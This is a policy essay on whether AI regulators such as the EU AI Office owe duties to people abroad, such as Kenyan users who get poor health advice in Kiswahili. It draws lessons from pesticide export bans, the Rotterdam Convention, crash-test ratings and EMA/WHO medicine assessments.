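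Another difficulty is that evaluators may not be independent of AI companies. Karya lists Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the organisations that trust it, along with the Indian government. Its evaluations may be honest, and companies need suppliers who understand Indian languages. But an organisation that depends on AI companies for income has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, so a regulator should be cautious about using it as an auditor. Funding evaluators with public money or a levy on all developers would reduce the conflict of interest, as long as no company could choose its own evaluator.

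Local evaluators could ask for some of the rights that better-known ones have obtained. Apollo Research negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. A Kenyan lab with the same right could at least tell people that a company had refused to let it test medical advice. It should also ask to choose its own questions, publish its results by a fixed date, receive a written reply and test the model again after any fix. A lab with an ordinary account can already choose its questions and publish by a date it sets, within the company's terms of use, but it would need a contract or a law to secure the reply and the retest.

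## Should a regulator protect people abroad, and how have other industries done it?

A Kenyan lab that wants a reply from OpenAI, and a retest after any fix, could seek both under Kenyan law. The European Commission could also demand them on the lab's behalf, but it would need a reason to spend staff time on people outside the EU. It has a good reason when it already knows that a model is unsafe and only has to tell someone, and a weaker one when it would have to pay for new tests. Export bans make sense only for the few AI products that have hardly any legitimate use. Governments, charities and international bodies have tried versions of warnings, testing and export bans for pesticides, cars and medicines, with mixed results.

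### Why regulators look inward

A regulator can use only the powers its legislature gives it. The AI Office enforces an Act about harm in the Union, so an official would struggle to find an article that justified spending a year on the malaria advice AI models give in Kiswahili. A company could also challenge any order that went beyond the Act.

Budgets and voters also give the Office more reason to protect Europeans than people abroad. European taxpayers fund it, and members of the European Parliament answer to European voters. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice to parents in Lyon, French newspapers would ask what the Office had done about it, but officials in Brussels would probably not lose their jobs over the same advice in Mombasa.

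Some governments also leave foreigners out of their cost-benefit analysis. The White House's budget office tells American agencies to focus on how rules affect citizens and residents, and to report effects abroad separately. A 2023 revision of this guidance gave agencies more room to count global effects, but President Trump ordered a return to the older version in January 2025.

Counting harm abroad can greatly change the result of a cost-benefit analysis. When the first Trump administration stopped counting most climate damage outside the United States, the official estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide fell from about $50 to $7 at the same discount rate. Suppose an AI rule costs $10 million and prevents $4 million of harm at home and $30 million abroad. The rule fails a test that counts only domestic benefits, even though its total benefits are more than three times its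 cost.

The EU's treaties require it to take account of its development aims in policies likely to affect developing countries. This duty could justify asking how guidance on AI would affect Kenya, but it is too general to require a test in Kiswahili.

A regulator's powers can also extend to protecting people abroad. Two industry associations challenged a Belgian ban on exporting certain dangerous chemicals, arguing that the federal government had no power to impose it. In *Arrêt n° 44/2026* (2026), Belgium's constitutional court found no sign that the federal government's power to protect health and the environment stopped at the Belgian border. It pointed out that harm can cross borders and that exported products can come back. The drafters of the 1998 law behind the ban had wanted to protect developing countries that lacked adequate rules.

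The case was about how Belgium divides powers between its federal government and its regions, so it shows that a government may protect people abroad but not that it must. Another Belgian court still had to rule on the ban itself.

### The case for a wider duty

Eyal Benvenisti, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, made the best-known argument for such a duty in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013). A trustee manages something for others' benefit. Benvenisti argues that governments should act as trustees for everyone their decisions may affect, as well as for their own people.

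His summary of the article, *AJIL Symposium* (2013), gives three grounds. First, people cannot run their own lives if foreign governments make decisions that shape those lives without hearing from them. Second, all individuals have equal moral worth, so a government needs a reason to treat foreigners differently. Third, the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it for its own people owes everyone else an explanation. The first two apply to AI fairly well. The third is harder to apply because a model is not territory, although the data centres that run it use land and energy.

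Benvenisti derives modest duties from this. Governments should take foreigners' interests into account, give those affected a voice, and accommodate their interests when doing so requires no sacrifice by the state. They need to make some sacrifice only to prevent catastrophes, and they may still put their own citizens first.

Suppose a developer's confidential report to the AI Office shows that its model often fails in Kiswahili. On Benvenisti's view, the Office should at least consider telling Kenya. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but breaking confidentiality might make companies less open with the Office, which would harm Europeans. Sharing a version of the findings without trade secrets would avoid most of that harm. New tests in Kiswahili would cost money, so Benvenisti's minimal duties would not require them for advice about fevers. His argument therefore supports sharing existing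 findings much more strongly than it supports new testing.

International law gives the idea some support. In 2025 the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in an advisory opinion on climate change. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, argues that the opinion supports his theory in several respects, including its rejection of a purely domestic view of what governments owe. But the court was discussing fairness between generations when it used the phrase, and advisory opinions are not binding. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of a research project Benvenisti led concludes that the law already imposes some duties towards outsiders, but neither those duties nor the court's opinion gives the parent in Mombasa a claim against the AI Office.

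Richard Stewart of New York University reached a related conclusion by studying how regulators behave. In *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (2014), he uses *disregard* for the habit of giving too little weight to weak or badly organised groups, so that decisions harm them unjustifiably. One of his examples is the body that harmonises rules for drug trials, which regulators from the EU, the United States and Japan ran with the drug industry. It broadly allowed placebos in trials despite ethical objections from doctors and some developing countries.

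Stewart writes about global bodies and explicitly leaves aside the neglect of weaker states. His argument does not apply directly to the AI Office, which has never claimed to act for the world. But if companies apply European rules everywhere, the Office's choices affect people in Kenya much as a global body's would.

Stewart's remedies are also useful for a national regulator. He doubts that a regulatory body's powerful members will share their votes, and he finds that members and funders control most of the ways to hold it to account. Outsiders are more likely to get transparency, an opportunity to comment, and reasons for decisions. The AI Office could publish draft guidance on which languages to test, invite Kenyan doctors to comment, and explain why it accepted or rejected their comments. Stewart concedes that a specialised body often cannot consider everyone it affects, and that disregard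 is sometimes justified.

Both arguments rest on the principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken literally, this principle would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything, because nobody can know who a decision will affect until they know what the decision is. A right to comment and get an answer is a more practical version of the principle.

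The principle also works better for some decisions than for others. If a European rule leads a company to move its graders from Kiswahili to Maltese, the rule has made people in Mombasa worse off, and they have a good claim to be heard. But if the EU never regulates advice about fevers, the parent is no worse off than if the EU did not exist. Her claim then has to rest on equal moral worth, which would require Europeans to help people as well as avoid harming them.

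### Objections to a wider duty

Companies often appeal to sovereignty. For *Sharp rise in EU export trade in banned pesticides*, Public Eye asked the Swiss company Syngenta about its exports of pesticides banned in the EU. Syngenta replied that it respects the importing country's sovereignty and that farming needs differ around the world. On this view, Europe should not withhold a product that Kenya wants.

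A government that doesn't know about a danger has not chosen to accept it, so respect for Kenya's sovereignty is a reason to give Kenya more information. An export ban is harder to defend on those grounds, especially when few companies make a product as good as the banned one. Kenya can buy most weedkillers from several countries, but it has few alternatives to the leading AI models.

Priorities differ between countries. In 1999 an American company withdrew a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, because it blocked the bowel in roughly one in 10,000 infants. Rotavirus killed only a few dozen American children a year, but hundreds of thousands in poorer countries. Suppose one child in 300 in a poor country would die of it and the vaccine would prevent half of those deaths. Vaccinating a million children would then save about 1,700 lives and cause about 100 bowel obstructions,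 most of them treatable where there is a surgeon. Yet developing countries were reluctant to use a vaccine that Americans had given up, and new rotavirus vaccines did not arrive until 2006.

An overcautious European rule on chatbots could do similar damage. The best reply is that a regulator should assess a product for the country where people will use it and let that country's government decide. But a government's priorities may not match those of the people at risk. A ministry that wants cheap pesticides for large farms may give little weight to the labourers who spray them.

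Cost is a fairly weak objection. The review and translation work for a 100-language test came to about 19,700 hours. At $50 an hour, that is just under $1 million, or about a fifth of a US cent for each person in the EU. The Office's experts are much scarcer than its money, however, and any time they spend on Kiswahili health advice is taken from their work on cyberattacks. The Office therefore has reason to hire Kenyan clinicians for the health work and to start with information it already has.

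The objection with the most historical support is that trusteeship means rule by outsiders. A Tel Aviv University account describes how empires used trusteeship to justify paternalism toward conquered peoples, which reinforced their exploitation. Benvenisti replies that his version limits powerful states and gives foreigners a voice in those states' decisions, but gives those states no right to intervene in other countries. This reply works for sharing results and for tests that Kenya requests. It works less well for an export ban that Kenya opposes, because Kenya would have a voice in Brussels but no vote.

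### Three duties

A regulator could take on a duty not to let companies export what it bans at home, a duty to share what it knows, or a duty to test on others' behalf. People can accept one of these duties without accepting the others. Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so they would put the export duty first. But the duty to share information is easier to defend against the objections about sovereignty and outsiders, because it leaves the importing country free to choose.

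| Duty | Precedent | AI version | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to export what the regulator bans at home | French and Belgian limits on pesticide exports | A clause against selling prohibited AI systems abroad | The exporting country |
| To share what it knows | The Rotterdam Convention and Global NCAP's crash tests | Warnings to governments and published results by language | The importing country or the buyer |
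| To test on others' behalf | The EU's opinions on medicines for use abroad and WHO prequalification | An opinion that the importing country requests | The importing country |

### Pesticides that Europe bans and sells

In 2024, EU countries approved the export of nearly 122,000 tonnes of pesticides that the EU bans on its own farms, according to Public Eye, a Swiss campaign group. That was 50% more than in 2018. Euronews' *EU exports of banned pesticides surge despite Brussels' pledge to stop* (2026) also reported the rise.

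The increase partly reflects how the trade is counted. The EU has banned dozens more pesticides since 2018, and a product that European factories had exported for years enters the total only after the EU bans it. The figures also come from companies' estimates before shipment, so actual exports may differ. The figures are good evidence that European bans do not stop exports, but weaker evidence that companies are shipping more of the same chemicals.

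About three quarters of the 93 destination countries for EU-banned pesticides were low- or middle-income, although the United States was the largest importer. Companies planned to send 59 countries more than 8,500 tonnes of products containing mancozeb, a fungicide the EU banned because it can harm fertility and unborn babies (Dowler, 2025, *EU banned pesticide trade expands despite promises to end it*). Kara Mackay, who campaigns for women on South African farms, told Dowler that the trade was a "blatant, obvious double standard".

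France was the first country to ban exports of banned pesticides, from January 2022, and companies soon found ways around the law. Some moved exports to other EU countries, according to Unearthed's *France still exporting prohibited pesticides despite landmark ban* (2022). Syngenta shifted some of its business to Germany, whose exports grew from about 8,000 tonnes in 2018 to more than 50,000 in 2024. The French law explains only part of that growth. Public Eye attributes it mainly to the EU's ban on the weedkiller glufosinate, which meant that existing exports of glufosinate began to be counted.

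The law also covered only finished pesticides, not the pure chemicals in them. Unearthed's *Loopholes in France's pesticide export ban allow growing shipments of toxic chemicals* found that France approved exports of 7,294 tonnes in 2023, slightly less than the year before, and that 62% of this was pure chemicals. One company's 3,044 tonnes of a pure fungicide was enough to make more than 15,000 tonnes of finished product abroad.

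France has since tried to close this gap with a 2025 law that prohibits producing, storing or moving the pure substances from 1 January 2026 (Batho, 2026, *Respect de la loi interdisant la production en France de pesticides interdits*). In January 2026, Delphine Batho, the member of parliament behind the change, asked the government how it would enforce the law.

Belgium's export ban took effect on 28 May 2025, as the Belgian health ministry had announced (SPF Santé publique, 2023). The ban has two lists of chemicals. Exporters may not send those on the first list outside the EU, and may send those on the second only for uses that the EU permits.

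The EU as a whole has not followed, although the Commission promised in October 2020 to stop companies from producing banned chemicals for export and planned to propose a law by 2023. In June 2026 it confirmed that it would not propose one. In a statement reproduced in PAN Europe's *European Commission backtracks on promise to end EU exports*, the Commission argued that importing countries might buy "the same or worse" pesticides elsewhere, in which case the ban would only hurt European companies. It plans instead to work with importing countries and enforce existing controls better. Earlier in June, its *Commission Delegated Regulation amending and correcting Regulation (EU) No 649/2012* (2026) updated the EU's lists of chemicals under those controls.

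Whether the Commission is right depends on what farmers would buy instead. Suppose that European exports cause 100 units of harm in one country. After a ban, farmers there replace 70% of them with the same chemicals from elsewhere, 10% with something twice as harmful, and 20% with something a fifth as harmful. The harm becomes

70 + (10 × 2) + (20 × 0.2) = 94,

so the ban prevents only 6% of it. If farmers replaced 30% with the same chemicals, 10% with the worse one and 60% with the safer one, the harm would fall to 62.

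The Commission began an assessment in 2023 that might have estimated these shares, but it had not published it by July 2026, according to foodwatch's *EU Commission abandons ban on exports of non-approved pesticides* (2026). A letter from the campaign group PAN Europe (2026) cites a study commissioned by its coalition, which found that a ban would not threaten jobs, and a legal opinion that world trade rules would allow a ban. Neither the study nor the legal opinion covers what farmers in Brazil would spray instead.

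### An export clause for AI

The AI version would restore the export ban that negotiators left out of the AI Act. It would stop a developer in Berlin from selling a nudification app that is offered only in Kenya. A broader clause could stop any company that sells a model in the EU from switching off EU-required safeguards in other countries. That clause would need an exception for safeguards that the importing government does not want, or it would repeat the mistake made with the rotavirus vaccine.

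The French loophole has a close parallel in AI, where a model's weights are like the pure chemical and the app is like the finished pesticide. If the clause covered only apps, the developer in Berlin could send the weights to a partner in another country, who would build the app there. If it covered every model that can make such images, it would ban many ordinary image generators. Belgium's second list suggests a compromise of letting companies export a model only for uses legal in the EU. This could work in a contract with a business but would be almost impossible to enforce against someone who had downloaded the weights.

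Moving a software company's legal home is also easier than moving a chemical plant. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so a clause that applied only to companies based in the EU would affect few models.

An export clause would not stop the bad advice about the fever, because no European rule bans the model that gives it. The clause would still be worth having for nudification apps. A buyer in Kenya might find another app, as the Commission argues about pesticides, but Europe would lose no legitimate industry by refusing to sell them.

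### The Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention, the main international agreement on trade in dangerous chemicals, relies on information and consent. It has been in force since 2004 and had 165 parties in 2023. The Convention's *How it works* describes the procedure, called *prior informed consent*.

1. A country that bans or severely restricts a chemical notifies the Convention's secretariat, which sends a summary to all the others.
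2. A committee of government experts reviews the chemical, and the parties decide whether to add it to a list.
3. Every party receives guidance on each listed chemical and must decide whether to accept imports of it.
4. The secretariat circulates these decisions every six months, and exporting countries must make sure that their companies respect them.

Under a separate rule, a country that exports a chemical it has banned at home must notify each importing country before the first shipment and every year after that, even if the chemical is not on the list.

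The Convention has probably reduced the trade somewhat. *Are International Environmental Policies Effective?* (Nunez-Rocha and Martínez-Zarzoso, 2019) found that poorer countries' imports of hazardous chemicals from rich ones fell by about 7% after the exporting country ratified the Convention. *The effectiveness of global chemicals treaties* (Selin, 2023) discusses a larger study, in which trade in more than 70% of 46 listed chemicals declined between 2004 and 2019, though private farming standards and other causes may have contributed.

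The same study found that 40% of the trade by volume went to countries that had refused consent. A few chemicals shipped in bulk strongly influence that percentage, so it doesn't mean that refusals fail 40% of the time. But it does show that a right to refuse is worth much less when the exporting country doesn't enforce it.

A few countries can also block an addition to the list. In 2025 Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay and Venezuela objected to listing products that contain the weedkiller paraquat, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Burkina Faso had proposed the listing after poisonings among its farmers. Uruguay reminded the meeting that a listing is not a ban. The five governments may have had good reasons to want paraquat for their own farms, but their objection denied every other country the full consent procedure.

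For AI, each country could name an official to receive warnings. If the AI Office learned that a model's safeguards failed in Kiswahili, it would send the Kenyan official a short data sheet with the model's version, the languages tested and the failure rates. Kenya could then warn its clinics or refuse to buy the model. Warnings about weapons and cyberattacks would have to stay confidential until the developer had fixed the problem.

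Much of the procedure would need to change. Paraquat is the same chemical every year, but a developer may replace its model every two months, so an annual notice would nearly always be out of date. The Convention's notices also follow bans, and AI regulators rarely ban a model. Customs officers can't stop a download the way they can stop a drum of weedkiller at the port of Mombasa. Most importantly, a regulator can share only what someone has found out, so the data sheet will be blank if nobody has tested the model in Kiswahili.

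### Crash tests in India and Africa

Car safety improved in India partly because a charity produced the missing information itself. Global NCAP, based in London, buys a popular car in the version with the least safety equipment. A laboratory crashes it at 64 kilometres an hour into a barrier that covers 40% of the car's width. Instruments in crash-test dummies measure the likely injuries, and Global NCAP publishes a rating of zero to five stars with a video of the crash.

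In January 2014, Global NCAP released results for five small cars sold in India: the Maruti Suzuki Alto 800, Tata Nano, Ford Figo, Hyundai i10 and Volkswagen Polo. None had airbags, and all five got zero stars for protecting adults. The Polo sold in Europe had five stars from the European test programme. Volkswagen quickly withdrew the version without airbags from India, and the Indian Polo with two airbags got four stars.

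Indian law changed more slowly. India began to require crash tests at 56 kilometres an hour for new models in October 2017 and for all new cars two years later. It made driver airbags compulsory in 2019. In 2018, Tata's Nexon became the first Indian-made car to earn five stars from Global NCAP, and manufacturers started to advertise their ratings. The Indian government launched its own rating programme, Bharat NCAP, in October 2023.

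Volkswagen's response is the clearest effect of the tests, because it came immediately and concerned the exact fault they had exposed. Global NCAP probably also sped up the new laws, but India might have adopted them anyway, since other countries had used similar rules for years. The number of lives the tests saved is even harder to estimate. Road deaths in India rose from about 140,000 in 2014 to more than 170,000 in 2023, but most of the people killed were not in cars.

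Global NCAP extended its work to Africa in 2017 with South Africa's Automobile Association. A new Nissan pickup, the NP300 Hardbody, got zero stars in 2018. The two organisations later crashed a new Hardbody into a used European Nissan Navara that cost about the same. They concluded that the Hardbody's driver would probably have died and the Navara's would probably have walked away. Change has been slower in Africa than in India, which has a much larger market for new cars.

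In a similar program for AI, an independent group would test the free version of each leading chatbot, as Global NCAP buys the cheapest car, and ask it the same few hundred questions in several languages. Local doctors would adapt the health questions. The group would publish the failure rate for each language beside the rate for English or French, with examples of the worst answers. It would not need a regulator's permission, but the AI Office could help by requiring developers to publish their own results in the same format.

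Cars are easier to rate than AI models because a manufacturer usually sells the same design for years. If a developer releases six models a year and a full test takes six weeks, the published rating will describe the current model less than a third of the time. The group could run a short test within days of each release and a full test once a year, and label every result with the model's version and the date.

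A crash test also measures something that matters to every driver, but people use a chatbot for homework, medicine and much else. A single star rating for a model would hide too much, so each use would need its own result. The group would also have to keep most of its test questions secret. Companies can design for either kind of test, but a stronger car body will protect people in many crashes, while a model that has memorised the questions may fail on new ones.

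Downloads are less of a problem here than for an export ban. An open-weight model's weights do not change after download, so a test result for them stays valid as long as a clinic uses them unaltered.

### Medicines for patients outside Europe

Under a 2004 EU law, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) can assess a medicine for use outside the EU, through a procedure now called EU-M4all. The manufacturer first asks whether its product qualifies, which depends on how important the disease is for public health. It then submits the same kinds of evidence it would need for approval in Europe. EMA's scientific committee assesses this evidence with the World Health Organization (WHO) and can bring in experts from the countries that may use the medicine. The committee weighs the benefits and risks for patients there and publishes an opinion. Each country's regulator decides how to use the opinion.

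Mosquirix, the first malaria vaccine, went through this procedure. Its main trial involved about 15,500 children in seven African countries. Four doses reduced malaria cases by a little over a third in the older age group. EMA gave a positive opinion in July 2015 because even partial protection could prevent a great deal of illness in Africa. A European regulator might reasonably have hesitated over such a modest effect if malaria were rare and easy to treat where people would use the vaccine.

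African children still had to wait because WHO asked for pilot programmes first. These began in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi in 2019. Deaths among young children fell by 13% in the pilot areas, compared with similar areas that did not yet have the vaccine. WHO recommended wider use in October 2021, and Cameroon began the first routine programme outside the pilots in January 2024, more than eight years after EMA's opinion.

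EMA has issued about one of these opinions a year, or fewer. One difficulty was that the countries an opinion was meant for could see it as second-best if the medicine wasn't also approved in Europe. EMA can now assess a medicine for both markets at once, as it did in 2025 with lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV. A joint assessment would suit AI well, since one evaluation of a model could produce separate findings for Lyon and Mombasa.

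WHO prequalification works on a larger scale because UN agencies and other large buyers use its list of prequalified medicines to decide what to buy. WHO publishes the kinds of medicines it needs, and manufacturers apply. Its assessors, many of whom come from national regulators, examine the data, and inspectors visit the factories. WHO can also share its full assessment with a national regulator, which then aims to decide within 90 days instead of repeating the assessment from the beginning.

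In 2004 WHO removed several HIV medicines made by the Indian companies Cipla and Ranbaxy from its list, after inspectors found problems at the laboratories that had compared the drugs with the original brands. The companies had a strong reason to repeat the comparisons because they could lose large orders.

For AI, the importing country should request the assessment. A drug company applies to EMA because it wants to sell its product, but OpenAI already has users in Mombasa and would gain little from an opinion that might be negative. Kenya's health ministry could ask the AI Office, or a European safety institute, to assess one version of ChatGPT for one purpose, such as advising parents in Kiswahili about fevers. Kenyan clinicians would write the questions and sit on the panel, perhaps through a shared regional lab. EU law could require developers to cooperate as a condition of selling in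 Europe. The ministry would then decide whether to recommend the chatbot, buy it for clinics, or warn parents against it.

The Office would need a new legal power to do this, as EMA did. It would require little work from Europeans, because Kenyan clinicians could do most of it and the EU would mainly provide access to the model. Most of the objection about rule by outsiders would not apply, since the Office would act only if Kenya asked.

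AI differs from medicines most in how fast it changes. Mosquirix had the same formula in 2024 as in 2015, while the model behind ChatGPT changed many times in half that period. A regulator's opinion on an AI model would have to include a short test that the developer repeats before each update, and the opinion would lapse if the failure rate rose above an agreed limit. American regulators already do something similar for medical devices that use AI, by approving some planned changes in advance.

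An opinion could also mislead people about other uses. A pharmacist is unlikely to recommend a drug that WHO assessed for malaria to someone with a broken arm, but a parent who hears that the ministry has approved ChatGPT for questions about fevers may well trust it about a snakebite too. The ministry could reduce this risk by offering the approved service under its own name and limiting it to children's fevers.

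Prequalification would suit a chatbot that a ministry buys for its clinics better than a free one, because a free chatbot has no large buyer who can withhold an order. A clinic that downloads an open-weight model could also use an opinion, by checking that the file's digital fingerprint matches that of the version the panel tested. If a start-up in Nairobi has since trained the model on more Kiswahili, the fingerprints will differ and the new version will need its own test.
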